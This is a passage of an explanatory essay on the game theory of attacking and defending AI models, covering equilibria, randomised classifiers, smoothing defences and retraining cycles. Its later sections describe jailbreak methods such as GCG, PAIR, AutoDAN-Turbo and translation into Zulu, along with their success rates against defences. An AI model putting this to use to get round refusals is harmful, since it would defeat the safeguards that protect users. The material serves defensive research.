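Sion and Wolfe proved that neither side can improve on these guarantees, and Aspect and Ewerhart give the same two numbers. Rescaled to a success rate from 0 to 100%, the attacker can guarantee 66.7%, while the defender can only guarantee holding the attacker to 71.4%. The order of moves therefore matters here even with mixed strategies. The game also has no approximate equilibrium when ε is below 1/21 on the original payoff scale. In an approximate equilibrium with payoff u, the attacker's mixture guarantees at least u − ε and the defender's concedes at most u + ε, so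 the two guarantees could differ by at most 2ε, but on that scale they differ by 2/21.

According to Aspect and Ewerhart, the outcome depends on which player gets closest to 1/2 while staying below it, and on a continuum whoever responds second can always get closer. The defender who uses the mixture above still has a proven bound of 3/7, so a game can have a guarantee without an equilibrium. But a training process that stops only when neither side can gain more than a tiny amount would never stop.

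The result is also fragile. Aspect and Ewerhart replace the 1/2 in the payoff function with a number α. The game has a value of 1/3 for any α between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 for any α between 1/3 and 1/2. It has no value only when α is exactly 1/2, but a tiny change in α from one side of 1/2 to the other shifts the value by 1/6.

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive probabilities as mixed strategies. These can place weight "just under" 1/2 without placing it on any particular number. In the Sion–Wolfe game, they find one such equilibrium with a payoff of 2/5 and another with 1/3, depending on which player can get closer to 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart object that expected payoffs may not be well defined when both players use such strategies, because the answer can depend on whose choice one averages over first.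 Khan and colleagues avoid this by taking limits of equilibria in finite games. However, a developer couldn't deploy such a strategy, because no computer can draw a number from the distribution.

### Repairs for games with jumps

Economists had a practical reason to look for other repairs. A firm that charges slightly less than its rival can win every customer, so profits jump where the two prices are equal. Reny describes the 1986 theorem of Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin as the result that opened up the field. It applies when each player chooses from a compact, convex region of ordinary space, and it makes three assumptions about payoffs:

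- Players can blur a choice slightly, by drawing at random from a small region around it, and lose almost nothing whatever the others do.
- Payoffs jump only along finitely many curves that link one player's choice to another's, such as the line where two prices are equal.
- The sum of all payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

A mixed equilibrium then exists and can be approximated by equilibria of increasingly fine finite versions of the game. The Sion–Wolfe game satisfies the conditions on the jumps and on the sum, but not the one on blurring. At x = y = 1 the players tie. If the attacker blurs x, it falls below 1 and the payoff drops to −1, and x cannot go above 1 to offset the loss. The theorem is hard to apply to chatbots because there is nothing halfway between a role-play jailbreak and a request in Zulu.

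In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame restored equilibrium by changing the payoffs at the points where they jump. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with two shops on a street one unit long. Shop 1 may locate anywhere from 0 to 0.8, shop 2 anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and customers go to the nearer shop. Shop 1 does best just below 0.8, where it gets nearly 80% of the customers, but if both shops are at 0.8 they split the customers equally, so no exact equilibrium exists. Simon and Zame would leave the split at 0.8 undetermined and let the solution set it. Here the solution gives 80% of the customers to shop 1 and 20% to shop 2, and both shops can then locate at 0.8. In general, they allow any average of the payoffs that nearby choices approach, and prove that some selection of these averages gives the game an equilibrium.

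Rewriting payoffs may be reasonable when customers don't care which shop they use, but a developer can't choose an attack's success rate on a particular model, because that rate is a fact about the model. Rewriting payoffs can also remove the best move. *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions* (Bich and Laraki, 2017) uses a stricter version of the idea, but Khan and colleagues show that it still allows equilibria in which someone plays a strictly dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. In their example, a player earns y for any y above 0 and up to 1, and earns 2 for y = 0. If the payoff at 0 is replaced by the limit of nearby payoffs, which is 0, the best choice appears to be y = 1. In the same way, an analysis could miss a single prompt that works when all its close variants fail.

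Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, keeps the payoffs as given but requires better-reply security. Whenever strategies approach a combination that isn't an equilibrium and the payoffs approach a limit, some player must have a strategy that earns strictly more than their payoff in that limit, even if the others deviate slightly from that combination. A game with compact strategy sets has a mixed equilibrium if this holds for its mixed strategies.

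To show that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium, it is enough to check that each side can secure its payoffs. This means that, whatever the two mixtures are, each side has a strategy that does nearly as well as its current one against every slight variation of the other's mixture. The Sion–Wolfe game has no equilibrium, so it must fail this test. A game can also fail the test and still have a mixed equilibrium, as the game with A, B and C does at t = 0.7. For a chatbot, the test would require that whenever an attack works, the attacker also has one that works nearly as well on every slightly different version of the model. The equilibrium would then exist partly because small updates don't stop attacks, which is bad for the developer.

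A short proof in Reny's survey shows how much of this theory depends on results for finite games. Suppose no equilibrium exists, and that near every combination of mixed strategies, finitely many replies are enough to give some player a profitable deviation. By compactness, one finite list of replies is then enough for every combination. But by Nash's theorem, the finite game with only those replies has an equilibrium, at which none of them is a profitable deviation. This is a contradiction, so the original game has an equilibrium.

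### The finite-prompt objection

A language model's prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible prompts. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a limit of 1,000 per prompt, there are about 10^5000. Each weight has a fixed number of bits, so there are also finitely many models of a given size. If conversations have a maximum number of turns, an attacker has finitely many plans to choose from. The debate about continuity may therefore be irrelevant to language models.

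The objection is right about existence. Von Neumann's theorem applies, and no jump in success rates can remove the mixed equilibrium. A 1958 theorem by J. E. L. Peck, which Aspect and Ewerhart use, guarantees a value even if only one side has finitely many strategies. The full list of prompts also contains every jailbreak within the token limit that anyone will ever find. But the theorem is about the game with that full list, which has 10^5000 rows, and no developer has ever solved a game that large.

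Computing the equilibrium by linear programming would require a constraint for every prompt. Dritsoula and colleagues found a shortcut for their game, but nobody has found a comparable one for jailbreaks. It is also unsafe to solve a coarser version of the game and assume the answer is close. When Aspect and Ewerhart restrict both players in the Sion–Wolfe game to evenly spaced points, the value is 2/5 if the number of intervals is even and 3/7 if it is odd, however fine the grid. With an odd number, no two points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the ties at y = x + 1/2 disappear. Three ways of restoring the ties give values of 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2.

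The equilibrium may also require many networks. Suppose there are n prompts and n models, and each model fails on a different prompt and is safe on the rest. The best mixture picks one of the n models uniformly at random, so each prompt succeeds as an attack with probability 1/n. Language models already sample their replies at random, so in principle a single network could do as well against an attacker with one try. It would have to give each reply the average of the probabilities that the n models give it. But the theorem doesn't imply that a network of the same size can represent this average, and averaging the models' weights generally doesn't produce it.

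If the developer has to deploy one of the n models without any randomness, for example because sampling is turned off, an attacker who can study that model succeeds every time. This is the ban on mixing again, and with n = 1,000 it raises the attack success rate from 0.1% to 100%. It can happen even though the game is finite, because von Neumann's theorem applies only to mixed strategies.

An update creates a new game, which also has an equilibrium, but it isn't necessarily near the old one. If no success rate changes by more than δ, the attacker's best success rate against the old equilibrium mixture rises by at most δ and the value of the game falls by at most δ, so the mixture's exploitability is at most 2δ. Khan and colleagues prove a related result for all games with bounded payoffs, showing that as the payoffs converge, limits of equilibria are equilibria of the limiting game. Their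 measure of convergence, like δ, is the largest change in any payoff, so a jump in the success rate of a single prompt can make it large.

Changing a small share of the payoffs can change a game's value. On a grid with 1,001 intervals, the version of the Sion–Wolfe game whose ties favour the defender differs from the version whose ties favour the attacker in 1,003 of about a million cells, or 0.1%. Yet Aspect and Ewerhart's values for the two versions are 1/3 and 1/2, which correspond to success rates of 66.7% and 75%. Testing randomly chosen cells would reveal almost no difference between the two games.

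The table below lists which hypotheses each kind of abrupt change violates, assuming that all of them held before the change. If a hypothesis fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that an equilibrium exists, though the game may still have one.

| Kind of change | Finite lists, mixing allowed (von Neumann, Nash) | Compact sets, mixing allowed (Glicksberg) | One fixed model (Sion) |
|---|---|---|---|
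| Switch of best attack | None | None | None |
| Jump in success rate | None | Continuity of payoffs | Lower semicontinuity or quasiconvexity in the model's settings, or both |
| Newly found family | None, but the old bound is for a game without the new family | None if the new family's success rate is continuous; the old bound is still for the smaller game | None if the new family's success rate meets the same conditions; the old bound is still for the smaller game |

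## Proofs about classifiers under attack

The attacks allowed in the game are easy to define for classifiers. Usually, the attacker can change each input by at most a fixed distance r. For pictures, r might be 8 of the 255 brightness steps for every pixel. A proof can then cover every attack within that distance.

### Why no pair of fixed choices is stable

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analyses such a game for inputs with two possible labels, +1 and −1. The defender can pick any classifier that labels an input by the sign of a continuous score. For each label, the attacker picks a rule that moves every input with that label by at most r. The payoff is the share of inputs that the classifier then gets wrong. Both sides have infinitely many options, and Pinot and colleagues don't assume the compactness that Sion's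 theorem needs.

If the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. For example, the inputs for each label might form a bell curve on a line, with the classifier's boundary halfway between the two curves. The attacker shifts each curve a distance r towards the other. The halfway point is still the best boundary, so the defender has no reason to move it. Many of the attacker's changes are pointless, because they move inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or that are too far from the boundary to cross it.

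Pinot and colleagues therefore subtract λ times a penalty from the attacker's payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1. They try two penalties. One is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, which represents a limit on the number of queries. The other is the average distance moved.

When the penalty is the share of inputs moved, each successful move gains the attacker 1 and loses it λ. The attacker's best response is to move every correctly classified input within r of the boundary across it and leave the rest unchanged. When the penalty is distance, the attacker moves the same inputs only as far as the boundary, where a score of exactly zero counts as an error. The defender's best response is to predict whichever label is more common at each point after the attack, so wherever the classifier outputs +1, inputs labelled +1 must be at least as common as inputs labelled −1.

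Once the attack has responded to a classifier, the defender can do better by changing the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels inputs +1 to the right of 0 and −1 to the left, and r is 0.5. The attack moves all the +1 inputs out of the strip from 0 to 0.5. Any −1 inputs in that strip stay where they are, since the classifier already gets them wrong. Only −1 inputs remain in the strip, so the defender should relabel it −1. Pinot and colleagues prove that the defender can improve on every classifier in this way, provided that both labels occur everywhere, however rarely, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

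The attacker's and defender's best responses both change abruptly. If the attacker is penalized for each input it moves, the strip from −0.5 to 0 ends up with only +1 inputs, so the defender flips the labels of both strips at once. The flipped classifier misclassifies the +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 and the −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0 even if they aren't moved, so the attacker should now leave alone exactly the inputs that were worth moving before.

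The payoff changes less abruptly than the success rate of a fixed attack. When the attacker is penalized for the distance it moves each input, every attacked input sits exactly on the boundary. If the defender shifts the boundary from 0 to −0.001, the classifier gets all the attacked +1 inputs right again, so that attack's success on them drops from 100% to zero. But the attacker only has to push 0.001 further and loses just the few inputs that are now out of reach, so the best attack within distance r does about as well as before.

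Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because training against the current best attack always makes a different attack best. This is a failure to converge, but each fixed classifier still has a definite worst-case error, and a developer who could calculate it would have a guarantee. They also conclude that an attacker who commits before seeing the classifier always does strictly worse than one who responds to it. That doesn't follow from the lack of an equilibrium alone, because the two attackers may do equally well if the defender can approach the best classifier but never reach it.

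### Letting both sides randomise

The 2020 paper next lets the defender randomise, but not the attacker. Starting from any fixed classifier, the defender finds the best attack on it, then a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that using the first classifier with a high enough probability α, and the second otherwise, gives the attacker a lower payoff than using the first alone. When the attacker's penalty is the share of inputs moved, α must exceed both λ and 1 − λ.

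With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, for example, an attack that fools only the second classifier works 20% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.3, so it isn't worth making. An attack that fools only the first has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, down from 0.7. The improvement on each affected input is 1 − α, which has to be smaller than λ, so the proven advantage shrinks to zero as λ does.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, attacks carry no penalty and both sides may randomise. In the paper's coin-toss example, where the attacker has to randomise too, the inputs lie at three points on a line. Half are at 0 and have the label −1. The rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and have the label +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. L outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and R outputs +1 only to the right of 1/2.

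Each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. Against L, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0, and L already misclassifies the inputs at 1. If the defender tosses a coin between L and R, the inputs from −1 and 1 are always misclassified, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers give the label −1. But only L misclassifies an input moved left from 0, and only R misclassifies one moved right, so the attack on an input from 0 succeeds with probability 1/2. The error is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

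The general theorem is that

inf over classifier mixtures of (max over attacks) = max over attacks of (inf over classifier mixtures)

where the quantity inside is the expected loss, and "inf" is a minimum that the defender may only be able to approach. There is no duality gap, which means that the order of moves doesn't matter. The theorem requires a bounded, non-negative loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input. It also relies on a fact about the attacker's options: the distributions of inputs that an attacker can produce by moving each one at most r, possibly at random, form a convex and compact set. The set of classifiers doesn't have to be compact.

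An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal randomised classifier may not, because a score of exactly zero counts as an error. The attacker can move an input onto the boundary and get the full payoff there. But a sequence of ever better classifiers can converge to one whose boundary passes through a point the attacker can reach, and the error jumps up at the limit. An optimal randomised classifier does exist if the classifiers form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in their parameters, but classification error generally isn't. One also exists for any finite list of classifiers. In every case, the defender can get as close to the value of the game as they like.

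For a finite list of classifiers, the paper gives an algorithm for finding the best mixture, which alternates between finding the best attack on the current mixture and adjusting the weights. With four classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, its error is at most 0.04 after 10,000 rounds, provided that the best attack is found in each round. Finding that attack is usually NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. For neural networks, the paper instead uses a heuristic that trains the networks and adjusts their weights in the mixture at the same time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, mixtures of two or more networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

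### The dispute over randomised classifiers

The gain had looked much larger a year earlier. Pinot and colleagues had trained one network with standard adversarial training and a second on the images that fooled the first, then used the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, this mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under a gradient attack adapted to it, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

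Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that attacks of this kind are too weak because they follow the gradient of the average loss, which pushes the image in a compromise direction. Suppose an input is 0.9 from the boundary of each of two classifiers, the boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker may move the input by 1. Moving straight at either boundary crosses it and fools the mixture half the time. Moving in the compromise direction, diagonally between them, gets the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for linear classifiers, the adapted attack actually targets an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture, so it can fail even when a successful attack exists.

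Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. They rebuilt the two-network mixtures with five network designs and two measures of distance. In all ten cases, the mixture did worse under ARC than a single adversarially trained network. In one case, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the older attack and 40.7% under ARC, while the single network scored 45.7%. When they varied the weights in that mixture, it did best using only the adversarially trained network. Giving the older attack ten random restarts made it slightly weaker, raising the measured accuracy to 63.0%, because the images that maximise average loss aren't necessarily the ones that cause the most errors.

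ARC doesn't refute the 2020 theorem, which assumes that the attacker is penalized for each move and that the second classifier is an exact best response. A trained network may not be one. ARC's attacks stay within the distance r, so the game already allowed them and a proven bound would have covered them. The 0.55 figure was measured against particular attacks, so it might not hold against a better one.

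The follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), shows an advantage of random draws, which is that a randomised mixture's error under attack is never higher than that of its worst member. Averaging the members' scores gives no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which averaging is worse than either member alone.

When does mixing help? Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact answer:

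error of the mixture = average error of its members − average matching penny gap

All errors here are measured under attack. The gap at an input is the probability that the attacker could fool the drawn classifier by choosing a change after the draw, minus the highest probability of fooling it with one change chosen before the draw. In the three-point example, the attacker can fool both L and R at 0, but any one change fools the drawn classifier with probability at most 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. The gap is zero at the other two points. Half of the inputs are at 0, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's error is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

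A mixture can therefore beat all of its members, but with two labels some fixed classifier outside the mixture always does at least as well as the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct this classifier by choosing a threshold and answering +1 whenever the mixture's probability of answering +1 exceeds it. They prove that the mixture's error is at least the average error of these threshold classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At least one of them has an error no higher than that average, so it does at least as well as the mixture.

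In the three-point example, the coin-toss mixture answers +1 with probability 1/2 below −1/2 and above 1/2, and never answers +1 between them. A threshold below 1/2 on this probability gives a classifier that answers +1 on both outer sides, and the attacker can make it wrong about every input. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives a classifier that always answers −1, which is right about the inputs at 0 whatever the attacker does. Its error is 1/2, well below the mixture's 3/4. The coin toss was the best choice only because the defender was limited to L and R.

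This is compatible with the proof by Pinot and colleagues that some mixture beats any given fixed classifier, because their attacker incurs a penalty λ for each attempt, whether or not it works. Uncertainty about the result therefore discourages attacks, but it has no such effect without the penalty. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also measure the expected error of a single attempt and exclude attackers who keep trying, against whom randomness is less useful.

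A filter that either blocks or passes a request has only two answers, so its developer could replace a random draw among filters with a weighted vote. The vote takes more computation, because every filter has to process every request, whereas a random draw runs only one. The theorem also does not hold for more than two labels. Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several such cases in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error. They also identify three structural conditions the data must meet for randomising to help.

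### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* also uses randomness, but it produces a fixed answer and a proof about that answer. It adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The proof applies to the label that would be most common with unlimited copies, so a developer who uses a limited number has to allow for sampling error.

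An ordinary classifier can change its answer completely when an input changes very slightly. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that most of them get. The share of copies that get a given label changes gradually, because two slightly different inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, moving the input by 0.1σ changes any label's share by at most about 4 percentage points, whatever the underlying classifier. If 90% of noisy copies get the right label, that label keeps its majority for every input within a straight-line distance of about 1.28σ. The smoothed classifier's answer still switches abruptly where the share crosses 50%, but the calculation gives a minimum distance to the nearest such point.

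Smoothing works only if the underlying classifier still gives a clear majority answer under noise. Otherwise the guaranteed distance is zero. With two labels, smoothing is the threshold construction of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues with the threshold at 1/2. Their theorem implies that a smoothed classifier with some threshold is at least as robust as one that adds noise and answers once. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to remove the remaining randomness by drawing the noise once, storing it and using the same draws for every input. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

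### Smoothing against jailbreaks

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, applies the same idea to chatbots. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a repair step in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. They garble characters or words in each copy, then paraphrase, spell-check, translate or otherwise clean up the copy before giving it to the chatbot. The chatbot refuses the prompt if at least half of its replies to the copies are refusals.

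Their theorem concerns α, the probability that the chatbot refuses a single garbled copy of the attacker's prompt. With N copies, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − η if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/η) / 2N )

To guarantee refusal 95% of the time with ten copies, the chatbot has to refuse each copy with a probability of about 0.89. With 100 copies, a probability of 0.62 is enough. Lin and colleagues also test a version with two copies, which uses less compute, but the theorem can't guarantee 95% for any prompt in that case because its condition would require a probability above 1.

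The guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. With Gaussian noise, a developer measures the vote on one picture and gets a bound for every picture near it. Here, the bound for an attacker's prompt starts from the refusal rate on that same prompt, which the developer can't measure before seeing the prompt. Lin and colleagues instead assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the amount of garbling. Their results suggest that whether this holds depends on the attack. On Vicuna, a small open model, SmoothLLM's garbling cut the success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string of gibberish, from 95.2% to 8.6%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, only from 98% to 52%. An attack counts as successful in these tests when a judge, either a phrase matcher or another language model, marks the reply as an acceptance.

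If α is below 1/2, voting makes a refusal less likely. At α = 0.4, a single copy leads to a refusal 40% of the time, a vote of ten copies 37% of the time, and a vote of a hundred only about 3%. Voting also magnifies the effect of small changes to the model. An update that lowered α from 0.55 to 0.45 would cut the refusal rate with a hundred copies from about 87% to about 18%. Smoothing an image classifier limits how fast its vote shares change as the input changes, but nothing comparable limits how fast a chatbot's refusal rate changes after an update.

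The new defence did better than SmoothLLM against all three attacks in the study. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG to 0% and of PAIR to 20%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, fell from 80% to 38%, but went from being the least successful of the three attacks to the most successful. Lin and colleagues made the prompts for these tests against the undefended model. When they let PAIR work directly against the defence, it succeeded 22% of the time. They didn't adapt GCG in the same way because it needs gradients, which the defence doesn't provide, so the 0% covers only prompts made without considering the defence.

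Each guarantee covers every change in a set, regardless of how the attacker finds it. For smoothed image classifiers, the set is every change below the calculated distance. ARC or any later search method may find the worst change in that set but can't exceed the bound. The guarantee doesn't cover the printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition if they alter the picture by more than that distance. For text, Lin and colleagues describe erase-and-check, which guarantees that an attack up to a certain strength won't make it pass a harmful prompt as safe. It stopped GCG completely on Vicuna, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 37% of the time. Translating a request into Zulu changes nearly every character, so a limit on the number of altered characters would cover it only if the limit were high enough to allow almost any text.

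## Proofs about repeated retraining

A developer who patches a chatbot after each wave of attacks also influences the next wave, because attackers move to whatever still works. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers any model whose release changes the data it later receives, and examines whether such cycles settle down. One of its examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

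### Performative stability

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce in response to that model, such as the prompts in a chatbot's logs. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the last one provoked:

next θ = the setting with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data produced by its deployment returns the same model. The model is optimal for those data, so a developer who looks only at them has no reason to change it.

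A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we score each model on the data that deploying it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that if people respond strategically, deploying this model is the developer's best first move in a Stackelberg game. A stable model is closer to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because each side is responding as well as it can to the other's current choice.

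Some problems have no stable model. In one of their examples, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and the outcome. Every outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Each retraining moves θ to the current outcome, which flips the next outcome, so θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The earlier game with families A and B alternates for the same reason. When the best attack switches, the data change abruptly, even though every success rate varies continuously.

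### A speed limit on responses

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. The number γ measures this minimum curvature.
- The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in the data.
- The data move by at most s for each unit of change in θ. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that points have to travel to turn one set into the other.

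If s < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most sβ/γ. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires the data to change less than the model does.

A problem from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows what happens on either side of the limit. In its simplest version, the best model for a data point z is θ = z, and deploying θ moves the data point to 1 + sθ. With s = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is stable. With s = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and no stable model exists. With s = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but retraining from 0 moves away from it, giving 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on.

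Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition they drop. When the loss is linear in θ, retraining can alternate between two extremes however weakly people respond. The same can happen in the game with A and B, even if attackers respond gradually. If the share using A falls evenly from 100% at t = 0 to zero at t = 1, retraining still jumps between t = 0 and t = 1, because t = 1 is the best setting against any mix with even slightly more A than B.

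Now suppose that uneven training adds (t − 0.5)² to the developer's loss. Each retraining then halves the distance to 0.5 and lands on the other side, so t goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and on towards 0.5. If attackers responded more than twice as fast, t would not settle. If they all used the best family every time, t would end up alternating between 0.25 and 0.75.

The theorem also assumes that releasing the same model twice leads to the same data. A newly found family of attacks violates this assumption because attackers start sending different prompts to an unchanged model.

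*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even when retraining converges, the only stable model can be the worst one available. For example, suppose a model θ has loss ½θ² − zθ on a data point z, and deploying θ makes z = 0.8θ. The data respond weakly enough to θ for retraining to converge, since each round multiplies θ by 0.8 and so brings it closer to 0. But each model's loss on the data it produces is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

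### Agents who respond perfectly

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines models that accept or reject people, such as a bank's lending rule. In the standard theory, each agent knows the rule exactly, gets a fixed reward for acceptance, and can change its features at a cost that grows with the size of the change. An agent therefore moves exactly to the decision boundary or doesn't move at all, because stopping short earns no reward and going further adds cost without adding reward.

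Together, these choices produce a spike of agents on the boundary and an empty strip just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution can't be continuous unless nobody moves. Giving the agents different costs changes which agents move, but those who move still go to the boundary. Agents who optimise only approximately may overshoot the boundary, but they never stop short of it, so the strip stays empty.

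The effect on retraining is easiest to see with a single score and a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with a true score of x deserves acceptance with probability x, and agents will move their score by up to 0.2 to be accepted. If nobody games the score, the best threshold is 0.5.

A threshold of 0.65 is stable if everybody games it. Agents with true scores between 0.45 and 0.65 all move to 0.65. On average, 55% of them deserve acceptance, so the developer is right to accept them, and no other threshold does better on these data.

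If a randomly chosen 10% of agents never change their scores, some of them remain between 0.5 and 0.65, a range the other agents have left. Most of those who remain deserve acceptance, and judging by the current data, the developer can accept them by lowering the threshold to 0.5 with no downside. But strategic agents with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5 then move to 0.5. Only 40% of them deserve acceptance, so the developer raises the threshold just enough to exclude them, and the strategic agents who can reach the new threshold move to it. This repeats until the threshold reaches about 0.6, where the agents at the threshold are good enough to accept. The developer then lowers it to 0.5 again to accept the agents in that range who never change their scores, and the cycle restarts.

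Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for any non-strategic share strictly between 0 and 100%, no threshold is stable, even against small adjustments, and retraining oscillates between the best threshold for ungamed data and a higher one. The gap between the two narrows as the non-strategic share grows. In the example, the higher threshold is about 0.55 when 90% of agents are non-strategic. The theorem assumes that strategic and non-strategic agents have the same distribution of true scores, which is unlikely to hold for a chatbot's attackers and ordinary users.

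### Noisy responses

The noisy response model fixes this by making the agents imperfect. Each agent sees the threshold with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and responds perfectly to what it sees. Some agents overshoot and others fall short, which spreads out the spike and fills the empty strip. A threshold that is stable against small adjustments then always exists, whatever the honest share. Moving the threshold by h changes the combined distribution by at most h/(2σ). With σ = 0.1, a move of 0.01 shifts at most 5% of the distribution.

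Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated retraining and found that noise greatly reduced the oscillations. But the existence of a stable point doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach it. Their bound does limit how much the data can shift when the model changes, as Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem requires, provided that the loss is smooth and strongly convex. If γ/β is 1, however, the bound guarantees convergence only when σ is more than half the entire range of scores. Agents with errors that large would be close to guessing. Retraining may well converge with less noise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

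To argue that real responses are smooth, Jagadeesan and colleagues collect four cases from earlier research:

- American credit scores in 2003 ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates. The distribution of scores shows no spike there.
- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, but ratings don't bunch at the rounding points.
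- Scores on New York's high school exit exams did bunch just above the pass marks, because teachers adjusted them during grading. The bunching disappeared after reforms in 2012 took away most of that opportunity.
- In a field experiment in Kenya, an app rewarded participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who knew the app's exact rule mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't know it often moved in the wrong direction.

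The first two cases are weaker evidence than they seem. They show a smooth distribution under one fixed rule, but convergence depends on how the distribution moves when the rule changes. The exam case suggests that jumps are likely when people know the cutoff and fully control the score, as the teachers did.

Jailbreakers who copy a published attack seem more like the teachers than the borrowers. Noise smooths a combined response only if people make different errors, and a thousand people who paste the same prompt all succeed or fail together. They don't need to understand the model, because whoever published the prompt already found that it works. If a small update blocks it, they all need a new one. News of the replacement may take weeks to spread, so the response is gradual over time, but a tiny change to the model can still eventually make everyone switch prompts. However, some people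 add noise by editing the prompts they copy or by using ones that no longer work.

A minority of attackers copying whichever family currently works best is enough to prevent convergence. In the version of the A and B game where lopsided training has a downside, if 20% of attackers copy this way and the rest respond gradually as before, retraining ends up alternating between t = 0.417 and t = 0.583. The better family succeeds 39% of the time at both settings, compared with 35% at t = 0.5.

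### Adversarial training that never settles

Adversarial training runs the same cycle on the developer's computers. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a game in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other's last move. The defender picks a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the sign of the total. The attacker can shift each feature by up to r.

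Suppose r is 0.02, and one feature averages 0.01 for inputs labelled +1 and −0.01 for inputs labelled −1. This feature is non-robust because the attacker can push its average past zero. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01, so the feature points to the wrong label. Retraining on the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The best attack then shifts the averages the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03, so retraining makes the weight positive again.

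Balcan and colleagues prove that no non-robust feature can have a positive weight two rounds in a row, or a negative weight two rounds in a row. If the data contain enough of these features and the penalty on large weights is high enough, the classifier always relies on them and training never converges.

Yet the game has an equilibrium in fixed choices, unlike the game of Pinot and colleagues, which penalizes the attacker for pointless changes. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the averages of each non-robust feature exactly to zero. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the defender gives it zero weight. Because the weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by shifting the feature differently. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which uses only features that the attacker can't reverse.

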